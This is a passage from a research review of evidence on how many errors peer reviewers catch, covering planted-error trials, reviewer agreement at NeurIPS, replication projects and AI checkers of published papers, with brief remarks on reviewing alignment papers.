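| Definition of the outcomes | 28% | 43% | 95% | 57% |
| Who knew which treatment patients received | 20% | 16% | 57% | 24% |
| What happened to all the participants | 18% | 21% | 92% | 79% |
| Registration of the trial | 11% | 12% | 89% | 5% |
| Switched primary outcome | 11% | 2% | 61% | 23% |
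| Harms to patients | 10% | 25% | 97% | 92% |
| Concealment of upcoming assignments | 8% | 12% | 82% | 28% |

The false-alarm columns show how often people criticised an item that the specialists considered adequate. Across all nine items, checklist users found more than four times as many real problems as the journals' reviewers, but they also raised nearly twice as many false alarms (241, or about two per manuscript, compared with 131). Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the item. For trial registration, checklist users were right almost every time. For harms, they criticised nearly every paper whether or not anything was missing, so their 97% detection rate means very little.

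The journal reviewers criticised 19% of the inadequate items and 20% of the adequate ones, so on average an editor could not infer from their complaints whether an item had a serious gap. This comparison may be partly unfair to the reviewers, because Chauvin and colleagues would have counted even a sensible question as a false alarm if the item already met the specialists' standard.

The checklist also doesn't fully explain the result. The junior researchers had just been trained, knew they were in a study and had only one task, whereas the journals' reviewers had to assess the whole paper and didn't know that anyone would evaluate their work. Chauvin and colleagues suggest having junior people check the reporting first so that experienced reviewers can concentrate on questions that need expertise.

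A checklist can only cover what its designers know to ask about. CONSORT works because medical researchers have run randomised trials for decades and learned where the reports go wrong. Alignment research has nothing as well established, although Navaie's proposed code and scoring rubric are a step towards it.

### Readers searching for contradictions

The lowest detection rate comes from readers who knew something might be wrong with the paper. *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report* (Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues, 2015) used a published article about stem cell treatment for heart failure. The article contained dozens of discrepancies, which the study defines as pairs of statements that cannot both be true. For example, it reported 18.1% for a group of 200 patients, where any percentage must be a multiple of 0.5%. It also reported that a measurement fell from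 1,546 to 1,539, but the table gave the change as −29.3 instead of −7.

Cole and colleagues asked 260 people in seven countries to look for discrepancies in the tables and figures of a published article whose errors nobody had planted. The article had passed peer review, and after critics complained, the journal had its statistics reviewed again and let it stand. The researchers knew of 37 discrepancies before they started, and the readers found two more.

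On average, readers found 4.7% of the 39 discrepancies, and 62% of them found none. Most of them (82%) missed even the most noticeable one, a difference between the treatment and control groups at the start of the study. Nobody noticed that some figures implied a patient had a negative score on a heart failure severity scale that has no negative values.

Half of these readers were medical students, and the typical reader spent about 20 minutes on the task, much less than a journal reviewer would. Experience and effort helped only a little. Readers who had published research and spent at least the typical time found 11.5% of the planted errors. Many readers also didn't quite do what Cole and colleagues had asked. Only 30% said afterwards that they had searched both main tables for discrepancies, and many had looked at what the results meant instead.

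Some discrepancies may be typing mistakes, or percentages that leave out patients with missing data, but discrepancies can also be an early sign that something is badly wrong with a study. After Cole and colleagues showed readers the full list, 49% of those who gave an opinion thought the paper's conclusion was incorrect, and 22% thought it was correct. The readers hadn't found the problem on their own, but they could recognise it when someone pointed it out, which fits Leike's view that judging is easier than producing.

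### Objections to the experiments

Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, reviewed a paper with eight planted errors for a BMJ experiment. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, she recalls telling the journal that the paper would probably never be publishable. She listed three fatal flaws and offered to provide more, but the editors never asked for them. She suspects that many reviewers did the same, dismissing the paper in a quick paragraph before returning to their day jobs. Schroter and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their reviewers may have stopped once they had found enough errors to reject a paper.

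Stopping early must account for some of the missed errors, because a reviewer who stops at three will score three out of eight or nine, however many more they could have found. But reviewers who stop because a paper is hopeless should recommend rejecting it, and many did not. In Baxt's experiment, 82 of the 199 reviewers who made a recommendation wanted to accept or revise the paper. In the BMJ's experiment, 24% of untrained reviewers did not recommend rejecting the second paper. Reviewers who did not recommend rejection had more reason to keep reading, yet they found fewer errors than those who did. Stopping early also doesn't explain why most of the readers in Cole's study found nothing.

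Others object that planted errors are unlike real ones. Schroter and colleagues concede that BMJ reviewers rarely see papers as bad as the ones created for the study. Some reviewers discovered that the papers were altered versions of published articles. A few of these reviewers assumed that the work must be good, while others guessed the purpose of the changes and searched harder. People may also put less effort into an artificial task, or more if they know someone is watching. Reviewers in the BMJ experiment reported spending just under two hours on a paper, which is less than most surveys of reviewers have found.

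It isn't clear which way all this biases the results. Detection rates were lower in the studies that used real errors, at 20% for the omissions in Chauvin's manuscripts and 5% for Cole's discrepancies. Neither study measured quite the same thing as the BMJ experiments, since an omission may be harmless and a discrepancy may be trivial, but they give no reason to think that reviewers do much better with errors that arise naturally.

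A more serious limitation is that nearly all of the evidence comes from medicine, and the main experiments are more than 20 years old. Reviewers now have better software and more reporting guidelines. But Chauvin's manuscripts came from papers published in 2015 and 2016 by journals that endorsed CONSORT, and their reviewers still missed four fifths of the omissions. Researchers have also planted errors in other kinds of medical paper. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* describes ten errors planted in each of five articles from the journal *Neurology*, including a review and an observational study. But it was a trial of a teaching method for junior doctors, not a test of a journal's regular reviewers.

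Randomised trials are probably among the easier papers to check, because they have a standard design with well-known weaknesses and are reported in a standard order. A paper that tests whether a training method has removed deceptive behaviour from a language model has no equivalent template, so its reviewers may have to work out what could have gone wrong. But some machine-learning papers come with code that a determined reviewer can run. Experiments on medical reviewers can't show which kind of paper is harder to check overall. AI models have also been tested on the BMJ papers, which at least allows a comparison with human reviewers on the same errors.

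### Noticing an error and rejecting the paper

A reviewer who finds one fatal flaw and recommends rejection may have told the editor enough, even if the reviewer missed the other eight errors. By this standard, the BMJ's reviewers did much better than their detection rate suggests. Untrained reviewers found only 24% of the major errors in the second paper, but 76% of these reviewers recommended rejecting it.

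This success depends on the papers having so many errors. Suppose a reviewer has a 30% chance of noticing each major error, independently of the others. The reviewer would have about a 4% chance (0.7⁹) of missing all the errors in a paper with nine, but a 70% chance of missing the error in a paper with only one. The real chance of missing all nine would be higher than 4%, because some reviewers are much worse than others. But most published research that turns out to be wrong probably doesn't have nine fatal flaws, so the BMJ's rejection rates are a poor guide to how well reviewers would deal with an otherwise competent paper that has one.

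Reviewers also notice major errors and then recommend publication anyway. The 67 who recommended revising Baxt's fictitious paper had reported about three major errors each on average, and the 15 who recommended accepting it had reported between one and two. Perhaps they thought the authors could fix the problems, or did not realise how serious they were. Revision can fix some errors, but not biased randomisation, because the trial is already over.

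Every paper in the BMJ training trial contained major errors, so the trial could not measure how often reviewers would reject a sound one. After training, 92% of the self-taught group recommended rejecting the second paper, compared with 76% of the untrained group. The self-taught reviewers also found about one more error each, so they may have become better judges, or they may simply have become harsher. Giving some reviewers the original, unaltered paper would have helped to show which.

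### A range for one reviewer

In the planted-error experiments, a single reviewer caught roughly 25% to 35% of the major errors in a standard type of medical paper. Godlee's reviewers, who caught two in eight, and the BMJ's untrained reviewers on their second paper were at the low end. Baxt's reviewers and the BMJ's recently trained ones were at the high end. Allowing for reviewers who stopped early would raise the range somewhat, but nobody knows by how much.

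The detection rate for a particular error can be far outside that range. For a well-known and serious flaw like biased randomisation, it may be 40% to 60%, or a little more. For omissions it is probably below 20%, since two or three reviewers together caught only 20% in Chauvin's study. For contradictions between numbers in a table, 5% to 10% is realistic unless someone checks the arithmetic line by line.

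Many of the errors that matter in safety research resemble the ones reviewers usually miss. A paper may not mention that its authors tried 20 prompts and reported only the one that worked, or that the test questions had appeared in the model's training data. One reviewer would probably catch fewer than 30% of errors like these.

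## Whether adding reviewers helps

Journals usually ask two or three people to review a paper. If one reviewer catches about 30% of the major errors, several should catch more. The gain depends on whether they notice different errors and on what the editor does when only one reports a problem.

### Pooled detection

Pooled detection is the share of errors that at least one member of a group catches. Suppose that each reviewer notices a given error with probability *p*, and so misses it with probability 1 − *p*. If *n* reviewers work independently, they all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them catches it is therefore

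pooled detection = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each reviewer independently had a 30% chance of catching any given error (*p* = 0.3), two reviewers would together catch 51% of the errors on average, three would catch 66%, and ten would catch 97%.

These figures are too optimistic because 30% is an average over errors, some much easier to notice than others. In the BMJ trial, for example, reviewers found biased randomisation more often than any other major error. Extra reviewers add little for an easy error, since the first two or three have probably caught it, and each extra reviewer has only a small chance of catching a hard one.

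Suppose a paper has nine major errors and one reviewer finds 2.6 of them on average, about the same as in the first BMJ paper. The table gives three invented ways reviewers could reach that average.

| Chance that one reviewer notices each error | Found by 1 reviewer | Found by 3 | Found by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29% for all nine | 2.6 | 5.8 | 8.7 |
| 60% for one, 25% for eight | 2.6 | 5.6 | 8.5 |
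| 60% for four, 4% for five | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.7 |

Three reviewers working independently have a 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936 chance of catching an error that each notices 60% of the time. The chance is 0.578 if each notices it 25% of the time, and 0.115 if each notices it 4% of the time. The second row has one error at 60% and eight at 25%, so the three reviewers catch 0.936 + 8 × 0.578 ≈ 5.6 errors on average. The third row has four errors at 60% and five at 4%, so they catch 4 × 0.936 + 5 × 0.115 ≈ 4.3.

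In the third row, the panel finds nearly all of the four easy errors but usually misses all five hard ones. Adding seven reviewers turns up only 1.4 more errors on average. If each reviewer has a 4% chance of catching a particular error, a panel would need 17 reviewers for an even chance of catching it and 57 for a 90% chance.

An individual reviewer's chance of catching a problem can be very low. The manuscripts in Chauvin's study had about 2.5 journal reviewers each. When a manuscript failed to explain how researchers had concealed upcoming treatment assignments, its reviewers together caught the omission only 8% of the time. If they worked independently, each had about a 3% chance of reporting it.

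Differences in skill between reviewers are less of a problem for the formula. If an editor picks reviewers at random, *p* is the average chance of catching a given error across everyone the editor might have picked, and the calculation for that error still holds. The calculation fails when reviewers tend to miss the same things, for instance because the editor chose them all from one school of thought.

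### How often reviewers reach the same verdict

Few studies record which errors each member of a panel found. Most of the evidence on how much reviewers differ comes from their scores and recommendations.

*A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies of journal peer review, covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average intraclass correlation was 0.34, so only about a third of the variation in scores came from differences between papers. The average kappa for verdicts was 0.17. Even these figures may be too high, because small studies reported more agreement than large ones, which suggests that small studies with low agreement often went unpublished. Agreement was no better in the natural sciences than in the social sciences, and it was no better when journals hid the authors' names.

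Some researchers blame the statistic, because kappa can be low even when reviewers usually agree, if nearly all their verdicts are the same. Suppose two reviewers each accept 90 of 100 papers, and they both accept 82 and both reject 2. They agree on 84% of the papers, but kappa is only 0.11 because chance alone would produce 82% agreement. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal*, a study of a German journal, used an alternative version of kappa and found substantial agreement on which papers to accept. It did not find substantial agreement on which to reject, the verdict that matters most for stopping flawed papers.

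The best-known tests of agreement between reviewers took place at NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference. In 2014 its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent a random tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 26%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

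The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with 882 papers without telling the reviewers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, found that the committees disagreed on 203 papers (23%), compared with the 35% expected from random decisions. That corresponds to a kappa of about 0.34, twice the average Bornmann and colleagues found for individual reviewers. Again, about half of the accepted papers would have changed if the review had been rerun. Submissions had grown more than fivefold since 2014, but decisions had not become noticeably less consistent.

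*The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates the same kind of disagreement for another machine-learning conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), by using ordinary review records to simulate a second committee. With three reviewers per committee, the simulated disagreement for 2021 matched the disagreement in the NeurIPS experiment. In a simulation based on the 2014 scores, Cortes and Lawrence found that extra reviewers make decisions more consistent, but each one helps less than the one before.

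A standard formula for the reliability of an average gives the same pattern. If a single reviewer's scores have an intraclass correlation of ρ, the average of *n* reviewers has a reliability of

*n*ρ / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With Bornmann's 0.34 for ρ, the formula gives a reliability of 0.61 for three reviewers and 0.84 for ten. The scores of the paired NeurIPS committees correlated at 0.55 in 2014 and 0.59 in 2021, close to the predicted 0.61 for three reviewers.

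But a consistent verdict can still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both accepted the papers with the most references. To see whether the 2014 scores predicted anything useful, they counted each paper's citations seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, scores and citations had no significant correlation (0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was weak (0.22). One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

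Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. Citations are only a rough test of this, and they don't measure whether reviewers caught errors, since an influential paper can contain a major one. The accepted papers also had a narrow range of high scores, which makes a correlation harder to detect. Still, *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* found a similar pattern in grant applications. Pairs of reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81% to 82% of the poorer applications, but for only 33% to 35% of the best ones.

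### What discussion adds

Studies of grant review found the lowest agreement between reviewers. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. The reviewers did not agree on the applications' quality, either in their scores or in their written comments. They also differed in how they turned a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score.

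In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) used a larger set, with 412 scientists and 48 NIH proposals. They estimated that the average score of three reviewers had a reliability of only 0.2, and that reaching 0.5 would take 12 reviewers.

These results probably exaggerate the problem. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) explains that the NIH had eventually funded every application in Pier's study, so the reviewers were comparing good proposals with excellent ones. They might have agreed much more if the set had included bad ones. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports high agreement among the expert reviewers for a large European research programme. Grant applications also describe work that hasn't been done yet, so reviewers have no results to check for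 errors.

Discussion in grant panels brought reviewers closer to the rest of their own panel, but different panels came no closer to agreeing. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. Afterwards it was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between them.

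An editor should therefore not treat a unanimous panel as several independent confirmations. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the two committees reached opposite decisions on 24 papers even though the reviewers within each committee were unanimous. Discussion may still help reviewers correct misunderstandings, but the formula for pooled detection applies to what they noticed before they influenced one another.

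### Two explanations for low agreement

Low agreement can mean that acceptance depends partly on chance, which gives rejected authors good reason to resubmit. Beygelzimer and colleagues found that one committee would have accepted 15% of the papers the other rejected.

Low agreement between reviewers can also mean that they notice different faults. Bornmann and colleagues quote a researcher who regards too much agreement as a warning that some of the reviewers are redundant. Suppose half of a paper's errors are statistical and half concern the subject matter, and each reviewer catches 60% of the errors in their own specialty and 4% of the rest. Two statisticians would together catch 46% of all the errors. A statistician and a subject expert would catch 62%, even though they would hardly ever report the same error.

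Verdicts alone can't show which explanation is right. Two reviewers may reject a paper for unrelated reasons, or find the same error and disagree about how serious it is. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the area chairs, who oversee each paper's reviewers, about the disputed papers and received feedback on 99 of the 203. In 48% of the responses, the chair said the paper was borderline and the committees had no real disagreement. But in some cases one committee found an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other missed.

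The conference accepted a disputed paper unless one committee had found a fatal flaw, such as an error in a major result that the authors could not easily fix. It rejected four papers for such flaws after one committee had accepted them. The committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal in two other papers, and the conference accepted both. So the extra committee caught some serious errors, although most disputes were about something else. The experiment could not reveal errors that both committees missed.

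In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared the public 2021 reviews of 298 papers, each reviewed by two committees. They used a language model to split 2,319 reviews and decision notes into separate points and match those that raised the same issue. Most issues (81%) were each raised by only one reviewer. About a third of the reviewers' points had a match in the other committee's reviews, and only 12% had an exact match.

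On average, one reviewer raised 20% of the issues that anyone raised about a paper, three raised 48%, and six raised 83%. These figures overstate how much large panels catch, because they count only the issues that the paper's seven or eight reviewers noticed. To estimate what all of them had missed, Liu and colleagues borrowed a method that ecologists use to count unseen species. If many species turn up only once in a survey, many others probably didn't turn up at all. They estimated that, with enough reviewers, a typical paper would eventually draw about 90 issues in total. A single reviewer raises about 6% of these, one committee 18%, and both committees together 31%. If every issue were equally easy to notice, the formula for pooled detection would give about 40% for both committees. The estimated 31% is lower, as the nine-error example would lead us to expect.

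Most of these issues are not major errors. Many are requests for another experiment or opinions about how original the work is, and some are wrong. When Liu and colleagues had a language model check concrete criticisms against the papers, it found that the papers clearly contradicted 18% of them. That figure may be too high, since the model read the final versions and authors may have added what reviewers said was missing. Criticisms that both committees made were no more likely to be valid than those only one made.

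Reviewers seem to notice different things, which they must for pooling their reviews to help. But the study doesn't show how often a second reviewer catches a major error that the first missed, because it covered mostly accepted papers and counted minor comments along with serious ones.

### When only one reviewer reports an error

Pooled detection counts an error as caught if any reviewer reports it, but an editor may want more support before rejecting a paper. If each of three reviewers has a 30% chance of noticing an error, the chance that at least two notice it is only 22%. An editor who acts only when two of the three agree will therefore catch fewer errors than one who relies on a single reviewer. For an error that each reviewer has a 4% chance of noticing, the chance that at least two notice it is about 0.5%.

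Area chairs at NeurIPS seem to have relied on agreement in roughly this way. In Liu's data, their decision notes mentioned 6% of the issues that one reviewer had raised, 27% of those that two had raised, and 57% of those that three or more had raised. Correct criticisms were no more likely to be mentioned than incorrect ones. Chairs may consider issues that they don't mention in a short note, so the shares they considered could be higher, but a fatal flaw that only one careful reviewer finds could easily get lost among minor complaints.

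If the editor acts on every complaint, adding reviewers also leads to more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly reports a major error in 5% of sound papers, at least one of three independent reviewers will do so in 14% of them, and at least one of ten in 40%. The editor can avoid this trade-off between missed errors and false alarms only by checking the complaint or asking someone else to. Checking a specific complaint should be much easier than finding the error, as it was for the readers in Cole's study.

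### What larger panels can and cannot repair

If one reviewer is tired, careless or unfamiliar with a method, an additional reviewer may catch errors that the first one misses. Adding reviewers helps most when the editor picks people with different skills, collects their reports before they talk to each other, and follows up serious criticisms that only one of them makes. Most of the gain comes from the first few reviewers.

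Adding reviewers is a poor way to catch errors that hardly anyone notices. If each reviewer has a 4% chance of noticing an error, it takes 57 reviewers to have a 90% chance of catching it. At six hours per review and the academic wage that Aczel and colleagues use, those reviews would cost about $24,000. Making the error easier to notice would be cheaper. If each reviewer's chance of noticing it rose to 30%, three reviewers would do about as well as 27 would at 4%.

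A checklist can have that effect for a known type of error, as Chauvin's did for problems with concealment. Liu and colleagues gave 20 people a checklist that a language model had already filled in for each paper, and asked them to rank papers from NeurIPS 2021. They ordered 22% of the pairs differently from the conference's reviewers, compared with 48% without the checklist. This shows that a checklist can bring a reader's judgement closer to that of earlier reviewers, but not that it helps readers find errors those reviewers missed.

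Editors can't rely on a panel of any size to catch the shared errors that worry Bowkis and colleagues. If everyone qualified to review an alignment paper accepts the same false assumption, each reviewer's chance of catching it, *p*, is close to zero, and the panel's chance stays close to zero however many of them the editor invites.

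## What gets through review and how often it is wrong

If reviewers miss most major errors, published papers should contain many of them, unless authors rarely make such errors. Since 2015, large teams have repeated published studies, and between 36% and 62% of the findings have held up, depending on the project. Other researchers have used AI models to search papers for mistakes. The share of papers in which they found serious mistakes is smaller than the share of findings that failed to replicate. This is partly because a finding can fail to replicate even when the paper contains no mistake that a reader could have noticed.

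### Repeating published experiments

The Open Science Collaboration (2015), in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, repeated 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three leading psychology journals. Its 270 contributors used the original materials when available, showed their plans to the original authors and posted them publicly before starting. They tested one key result from each study, usually from the last experiment in the article. A replication counted as successful if it found a statistically significant effect in the original direction. By convention, a result is significant if data at least that extreme would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect.

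Of the 97 studies that originally reported a positive result, 35 replicated. About half of the findings in cognitive psychology replicated, but only a quarter of those in social psychology did.

Economics experiments replicated more often. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in Economics*, repeated 18 experiments from two leading journals, and 11 replicated. Several of the same researchers then tested one main finding from each of 21 social science experiments in *Nature* and *Science*, using samples about five times as large as the originals, and 13 replicated (Center for Open Science, *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?*, 2018).

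*Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) describes a project that planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers in laboratory cancer research. The team completed only 50, from 23 papers, mostly because the original papers left out too much about the methods or their authors did not share materials. Of the 97 positive effects the team could test for significance, 42 replicated.

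The newest and broadest results come from SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) tested claims from 164 papers in 54 journals, and 49% of the papers replicated. Replication rates ranged from 43% in economics to 63% in education, but education contributed only 13 papers, and the differences between fields could easily be due to chance.

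| Project | Original research | Replicated | Size of new effects relative to the originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Science Collaboration | Psychology, 2008 | 35 of 97 studies (36%) | 49% |
| Camerer and colleagues | Economics experiments, 2011–2014 | 11 of 18 studies (61%) | 66% |
| *Nature* and *Science* project | Social science experiments, 2010–2015 | 13 of 21 studies (62%) | about 50% |
| Errington and colleagues | Cancer biology, 2010–2012 | 42 of 97 effects (43%) | 15% |
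| Tyner and colleagues | Social and behavioural science, 2009–2018 | 81 of 164 papers (49%) | 42% |

The success rate also depends on what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 different criteria and got rates from 29% to 75%. The strictest required the original effect to fall within the replication's margin of error, so a replication that found a real but smaller effect could fail. The most lenient pooled the old and new data, so the original result counted as evidence for itself. The new effects were usually much smaller than the published ones.

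### Why a failed replication is not always a reviewer's miss

Some replications fail by chance. The economics replications had an average power of 92%, meaning a 92% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original paper reported. If all 18 original results had been accurate, one or two replications would still have failed. Seven failed, so chance explains only a small part of the failures.

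Selective publication explains more. Suppose 100 laboratories run the same small study of a real effect, and each has a 30% chance of getting a significant result. About 30 get one, and journals publish only those results. They tend to come from laboratories whose data happened to exaggerate the effect, so the published average is about 1.8 times the true size. If a second team then chooses a sample large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect of the published size, its actual chance is only about 43%, because the true effect is smaller.

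Nobody in this example has made a mistake, so a reviewer who read one of the 30 papers closely would find nothing wrong with it. The missing information is in the 70 studies that no journal published. Journals seem to select results this way. In a sample of 200 papers, Tyner and colleagues estimated that 90% of claims were statistically significant.

Selection this strong would not fully explain SCORE's results, though. Its replications had a median power of 99.6%, and with that power the team in the example would succeed about 72% of the time, well above the 49% that Tyner and colleagues observed. Some of the original findings were probably false, or journals selected results more strongly than the example assumes.

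Conditions can also change between a study and its replication. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as a stimulus. A team repeating it today must choose between Obama and the current president, and either choice could change the result.

Other problems lie in data that reviewers never saw. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) reports that the data needed to calculate effect sizes were public for only 4 of the cancer project's 193 experiments. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that SCORE's researchers could get data for 24% of 600 papers. They tried to reproduce the results of 143 papers and succeeded at least approximately for 74%. The rate was 91% when the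 authors had shared both data and code, but 38% when the researchers had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. Many of the failures may therefore be due to missing materials rather than wrong numbers.

Competent analysts can reach different answers even when they have the data. SCORE gave the data and research question from each of 100 papers to at least five independent analysts. About three quarters of the new analyses reached the original conclusion, and most of the rest found no effect or were inconclusive. A reviewer usually sees one analysis and can't tell how many others the authors tried.

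Fields that require authors to share their materials do better on this test. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026), from the Institute for Replication, covers 110 papers that leading journals published in 2022 and 2023 under mandatory sharing policies. Independent teams reproduced 85% of the results. When they made other reasonable choices, such as using different control variables, 72% of the significant estimates stayed significant and in the same direction. More experienced teams found the results less robust. The teams averaged 13 working days per paper, compared with a few hours for a typical review.

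### How much informed readers could have foreseen

Some failures were predictable from the published paper. Before the economics replications began, Camerer and colleagues set up prediction markets in which 97 researchers could trade shares that paid out if a given study replicated. A share's price can be read as the traders' estimate of the probability that the study would replicate. On average, they expected 75% of the studies to replicate, and 61% did. Studies with higher prices tended to replicate more often, but with only 18 studies the relationship was not statistically significant.

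The prediction market for the *Nature* and *Science* experiments correctly forecast 18 of 21 replication outcomes, which now looks unusually good. According to Twardy (2021), who led a later forecasting project, Michael Gordon and colleagues pooled four market studies with 103 replications and found that the markets were right 73% of the time, slightly more often than simple surveys. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, found a correlation of 0.43 between market prices and outcomes. They consider running a replication much more informative than forecasting it.

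SCORE's forecasters assessed 3,000 papers, and researchers checked the forecasts against 37 replications. According to *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, prediction markets were right 73% of the time and structured group discussions 68%. If half of all findings replicate, guessing would be right 50% of the time, so forecasters in these studies were a little under halfway between guessing and perfect prediction.

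Forecasters can predict whether a result will replicate without finding an error in it. Twardy notes that a simple model based on p-values, which measure the strength of the statistical evidence, performs nearly as well as a market. In the economics project, only one of the eight studies with a p-value below 0.01 failed to replicate, compared with six of the other ten. Reviewers could see those p-values too, so for some of the failures they either overlooked warning signs or didn't consider them serious enough to stop publication. An editor might learn more than a recommendation to accept conveys by asking reviewers how likely a result is to replicate.

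Automated forecasts have been less dependable. None of SCORE's three machine systems predicted replication consistently well. The Center for Open Science then ran a public contest, scoring each team by the average squared difference between its predicted probabilities and the actual results. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% earns 0.25. No team beat 0.25 in the first round, all 15 did in the second, and 8 of 15 did in the third, which used 41 claims about health behaviour. In the third round, 61% of the claims the models rated highest replicated, compared with 29% of those they rated lowest. The models could help someone choose which papers to repeat first, though many of the claims they rated highest failed to replicate.

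### Mistakes in machine-learning papers

Audits that search papers for specific mistakes come closer to measuring what reviewers missed. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker from GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 published papers from NeurIPS, ICLR and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR). One instance looked for mistakes, and a second removed those it judged to be false alarms. Both had instructions to report only objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, invalid proofs and numbers that contradict each other, and to ignore matters of judgement such as experimental design.

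The checker reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99% of papers. More than half were in the mathematics. The averages rose over time at all three venues:

| Venue | Earlier papers | 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 3.8 (2021) | 5.9 |
| ICLR | 4.1 (2018) | 5.2 |
| TMLR | 5.0 (2022–2023) | 5.5 |

Longer papers have more room for mistakes, and NeurIPS changed its rules during this period so that more of the files included appendices. Bianchi and colleagues therefore repeated the NeurIPS analysis on only the first ten pages of each paper, and the number of mistakes still rose. Authors may have become more careless as deadline pressure and competition increased, or newer papers may make more checkable claims per page.

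The researchers examined all 316 mistakes the checker had flagged in 60 papers and confirmed 263 of them (83%). They were assessing their own tool and knew what it had flagged, which may have made them more lenient. Some false alarms arose because the software that converted the papers to text had dropped a symbol, such as a square root.

Most of the confirmed mistakes were minor, but a few were serious. In a 2020 ICLR paper on optimal control, one invalid step undermined three of the four main theoretical results. A 2021 paper included a theorem that a certain kind of neural network always produces different outputs for different graphs. A human checker disproved it with two graphs of two unconnected nodes each, a counterexample the original reviewers could have found if they had looked for one.

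The share of papers with a serious mistake is less certain. The checker reported at least one "potentially substantive" mistake in 24% of ICLR papers, 31% of NeurIPS papers and 36% of TMLR papers, or 27% of the whole sample. But the researchers confirmed only 83% of all reports, and among the confirmed mistakes they agreed with 62 of the checker's 76 "substantive" labels. If the same rates applied here and each flagged paper had one such report, about 18% of papers would contain a real substantive mistake.

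That estimate could be too low, because the checker found only 60% of the errors that the researchers planted in a separate test and so must have missed many real ones. It also had no access to code or raw data. But the estimate could also be too high, because Bianchi and colleagues count a mistake as substantive if it could confuse a typical reader in a way that isn't obvious. One of their examples is a 2018 paper that described a dataset as 100 times larger than it was, a serious error that may not affect the paper's conclusion.

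### Counterexamples in mathematics

Mathematics allows a cleaner test because a single counterexample disproves a theorem. Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, describes such a test in *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). Gehrunger and four colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, extract the main theorems from papers on the preprint server arXiv and search for counterexamples. After a verification step, they sorted the results by severity.

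| Most serious finding | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 5.95% | 1.46% |
| Minor: an error with a simple repair | 30.49% | 16.06% |
| Edge case: the intent is clear but the literal statement fails | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| No counterexample | 35.67% | 60.58% |

The later figure for major errors represents two papers, compared with 39 in the earlier group. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, chance would produce a drop this large only about 2% of the time. The fall in minor errors also suggests something changed.

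Gehrunger thinks the likely explanation is that some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found. More than a quarter of arXiv papers from those two months acknowledged using AI, and many colleagues have told Gehrunger that they now check their drafts this way. Gehrunger also suggests that newer papers may contain more AI-written arguments, in which a model may have a harder time finding errors. We can't tell from the counts alone whether papers have become more reliable or whether they contain as many errors as before and the test has become worse at finding them.

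A search for counterexamples also can't catch a broken proof of a true theorem, and the model may fail to find a counterexample that exists. The 6% figure therefore probably underestimates the rate of major errors of all kinds, unless many of the reported counterexamples were mistaken.

### How long errors stay in the literature

Published errors can last for years. In *Detecting errors, fabrication, and misconduct in clinical trials* (2026), Jané and Mvududu describe the first two audits by their group, Audit Clinical Evidence. One examined three trials from 2019 of exercise as a treatment for depression in people with heart failure. The papers reported some of the same figures, and seven of the nine pairs of averages and standard deviations for the main outcome were arithmetically impossible for groups of that size. By the time of the audit, about seven years after publication, 17 meta-analyses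 and review articles had cited the results.

The other audit found that a small trial of resistance training had labelled its standard errors as standard deviations. The trial's reviewers had missed the mistake. With about 16 people in each group, a standard error is a quarter of the standard deviation, so anyone who believed the label would make the treatment look four times as effective as it was. Of 24 meta-analyses that reported an effect for this trial, 19 gave an inflated value.

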